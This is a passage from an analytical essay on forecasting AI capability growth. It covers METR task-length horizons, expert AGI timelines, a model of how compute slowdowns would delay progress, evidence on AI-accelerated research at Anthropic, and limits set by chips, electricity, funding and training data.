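This assumption has a large effect. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, starting at four months, then going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 21 months instead of 28. An unlimited number of doublings takes only

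4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

so the horizon would become infinite in July 2029. With the same data and a constant doubling time, it would by then have reached about eight working years. The measurements so far cannot show which of these is right, because the two curves have barely separated over the range that METR has tested.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gets much later dates by asking a panel of AI experts. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expect it in 2047.

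Part of the difference comes from the question the panel was asked. The panel's AGI has to do better than a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that is not mainly physical. A system could write software for years at a time and still not qualify as AGI because it was a poor negotiator or teacher. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, so its panel's date is probably too late.

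In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the AI Futures Project has made the opposite mistake. Using data released by OpenAI and Google on how their own employees use AI, he finds that the tasks it completes there are much shorter than the METR trend implies. The length of real research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with 80 percent reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* predicted. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, and Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less. Still, this is direct evidence that a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not mean 16 hours of an employee's ordinary work.

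### If compute grows more slowly

The time horizon and the compute behind it have both grown exponentially since 2019. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to the time horizon's growth if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill, an economist, also questioned the statistics behind the 22,000-fold estimate of algorithmic progress, and Becker works at METR.

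Their model has two parts. In the first, longer horizons come from more training compute or better methods. In the second, better methods come from experiments, and the number of experiments depends on how much compute a company has for them. If both kinds of compute grow in step, the result is

growth of horizon = *c* × growth of compute

where *c* is a constant and growth is counted in doublings per year. A company that slows from fourfold growth a year to twofold goes from two doublings to one, so its horizon also grows half as fast.

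In the example above, this raises the doubling time from four months to eight, so going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 27 months instead of 14.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models that come in several sizes. Within a family the methods are almost the same, so differences in the horizon should come from compute. They found that the horizon rose in a nearly straight line on a logarithmic scale as training compute increased about 10,000-fold, lengthening by about 37 percent with each doubling. However, they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

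The forecast uses OpenAI's plans for spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. With this slowdown, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as it would if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays grow, and week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

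These dates look too late, because the forecast started from the old seven-month doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach month-long tasks before OpenAI's planned slowdown began. It matters more whether the horizon depends on compute as the model assumes.

### How closely the horizon follows compute

Two quantities that both grow steadily will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Staff numbers and spending at AI companies also grew over these years, and either would fit the horizon's history fairly well. The tests on Llama and Qwen provide some evidence about the effect of training compute. But nobody has tested the claim that compute also determines how fast researchers find better methods, an effect that accounts for almost half of the horizon's growth in this model.

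Whitfill and colleagues also tested a version of the forecast that includes researchers' effort. Using an earlier estimate for OpenAI, they gave effort about two thirds of the weight in finding new methods and compute one third, and assumed that staff grows 1.6-fold a year. This made little difference. Halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50, and in the example, reaching the month-long task takes 25 months instead of 27.

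If AI systems that do research raised the effective amount of research effort tenfold every year, the same formula would give a slowdown of only 28 percent, and the month-long task would take about 19 months. The main model excludes this possibility because it assumes that extra effort is useless without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster on the same chips.

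There is now some evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the acceleration and attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI.

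If progress were strictly proportional to compute, it could double in speed only if compute grew twice as fast. Training compute at Anthropic did not grow twice as fast, so the simple rule appears to have failed there. However, the finding is hard for outsiders to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

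One piece of evidence from Anthropic fits Whitfill and colleagues' view better. In informal polls, the company's employees guessed that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these guesses very little weight, but even if the true figure was four or five, it was well above the gain in the company's progress, which only doubled. Something other than people's working speed was limiting progress, and a likely reason is that experiments had to run on a limited number of chips. The AI assistants also run on chips, so a company with more chips can run more assistants.

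Another reason for doubt is that reasoning models changed the trend without any change in the growth of training compute. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The clearest example is GPT-5, which Epoch thinks OpenAI trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, the model that did so well in Jones and Bergen's test. Epoch thinks this was because, at that point, improving a model took less compute with extra reinforcement learning than with a bigger first stage of training.

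GPT-5 took about two and a half times as much training compute as GPT-4, according to the earlier estimate. That should have lengthened the horizon by about half, given the slope that Whitfill and colleagues measured, but the horizon grew about sixtyfold. Better methods must account for nearly all of the difference, but OpenAI used a great deal of compute to find them. In 2024 it used most of its compute for experiments rather than for the final training of its models. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against forecasts based on the size of the largest training run, but much weaker evidence against Whitfill and colleagues, who count all the compute used for research.

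Long horizons also depend on inference compute. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models do on 43 benchmarks when they must answer without writing out their reasoning. Under this restriction, even recent models such as GPT-5.5 have a horizon of only about three minutes, although the horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's software tasks, but the gap between minutes and many hours suggests that models gain a lot from writing down their working, using tools and correcting mistakes.

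### Chips, electricity, money and data

If compute does set the pace, forecasts have to allow for limits on its growth, and one limit may arrive soon. Since 2020, developers have lengthened their training runs by a factor of 1.4 each year. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. It expects the leading developers to reach that length around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. By Whitfill and colleagues' rule, the horizon would double every five months instead of every four.

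The supply of chips is a tighter limit in the long run. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. The leading companies can increase their computing power faster than that for a while because others still own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production. At 2.5-fold a year, the same rule gives a doubling time of seven months, the same as in METR's original trend.

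Data centres already under construction indicate how much compute training runs could use over the next two years. The largest known one, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the speed MIT FutureTech assumes for each chip, it could perform 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months, 28 times as much as Grok 4's training took. A run that began in November 2026 would finish in August 2027, almost exactly in line with fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A nine-month run there would use about 70 times as much compute as Grok 4's, but by the time it finished the trend would require nearly 190 times as much. To stay on the trend, Meta would have to link two or three sites of that size or get more out of each chip, for example by storing numbers less precisely.

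Epoch AI reports that companies need about two years to build a data centre that uses a gigawatt, as much electricity as a million American homes. The largest sites are now close to that size. A hundredfold increase in compute, which takes less than three years at the current rate, would need about 100 gigawatts with today's chips. The United States uses a little under 500 gigawatts on average. More efficient chips will reduce the amount, but nobody expects them to become a hundred times as efficient in three years.

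Funding could sustain this growth slightly longer. Grok 4's training would have cost about $500 million at the rental price MIT FutureTech used. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, a single training run will cost $1 trillion in 2031, about as much as the whole world now invests in AI each year. Companies would pay that only if they expected a model to earn even more. Rising revenue has made each increase affordable so far, so the limit on spending depends on how useful the models become, which is what forecasters are trying to predict.

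Text could run short too. The amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute, according to the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. A nine-month run on all of Colossus 2 would therefore need more than 200 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, so a run with twice the compute of the Colossus 2 run would need roughly all of it. Developers can train on the same text several times, use video, or have models write new text. They can also spend more of the compute on reinforcement learning, which needs little extra text.

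The compute used for reinforcement learning may soon grow more slowly, however. When reinforcement learning took up only a small part of the training budget, developers could increase it tenfold without making the whole run much more expensive. Once it takes up half the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. Some of the rapid progress since 2024 may therefore have been a one-time gain. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written a series of essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

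METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and, according to Infobae, saw no sign that a shortage of methods, compute or data would seriously hold up progress during the next twelve months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times in eleven weeks.
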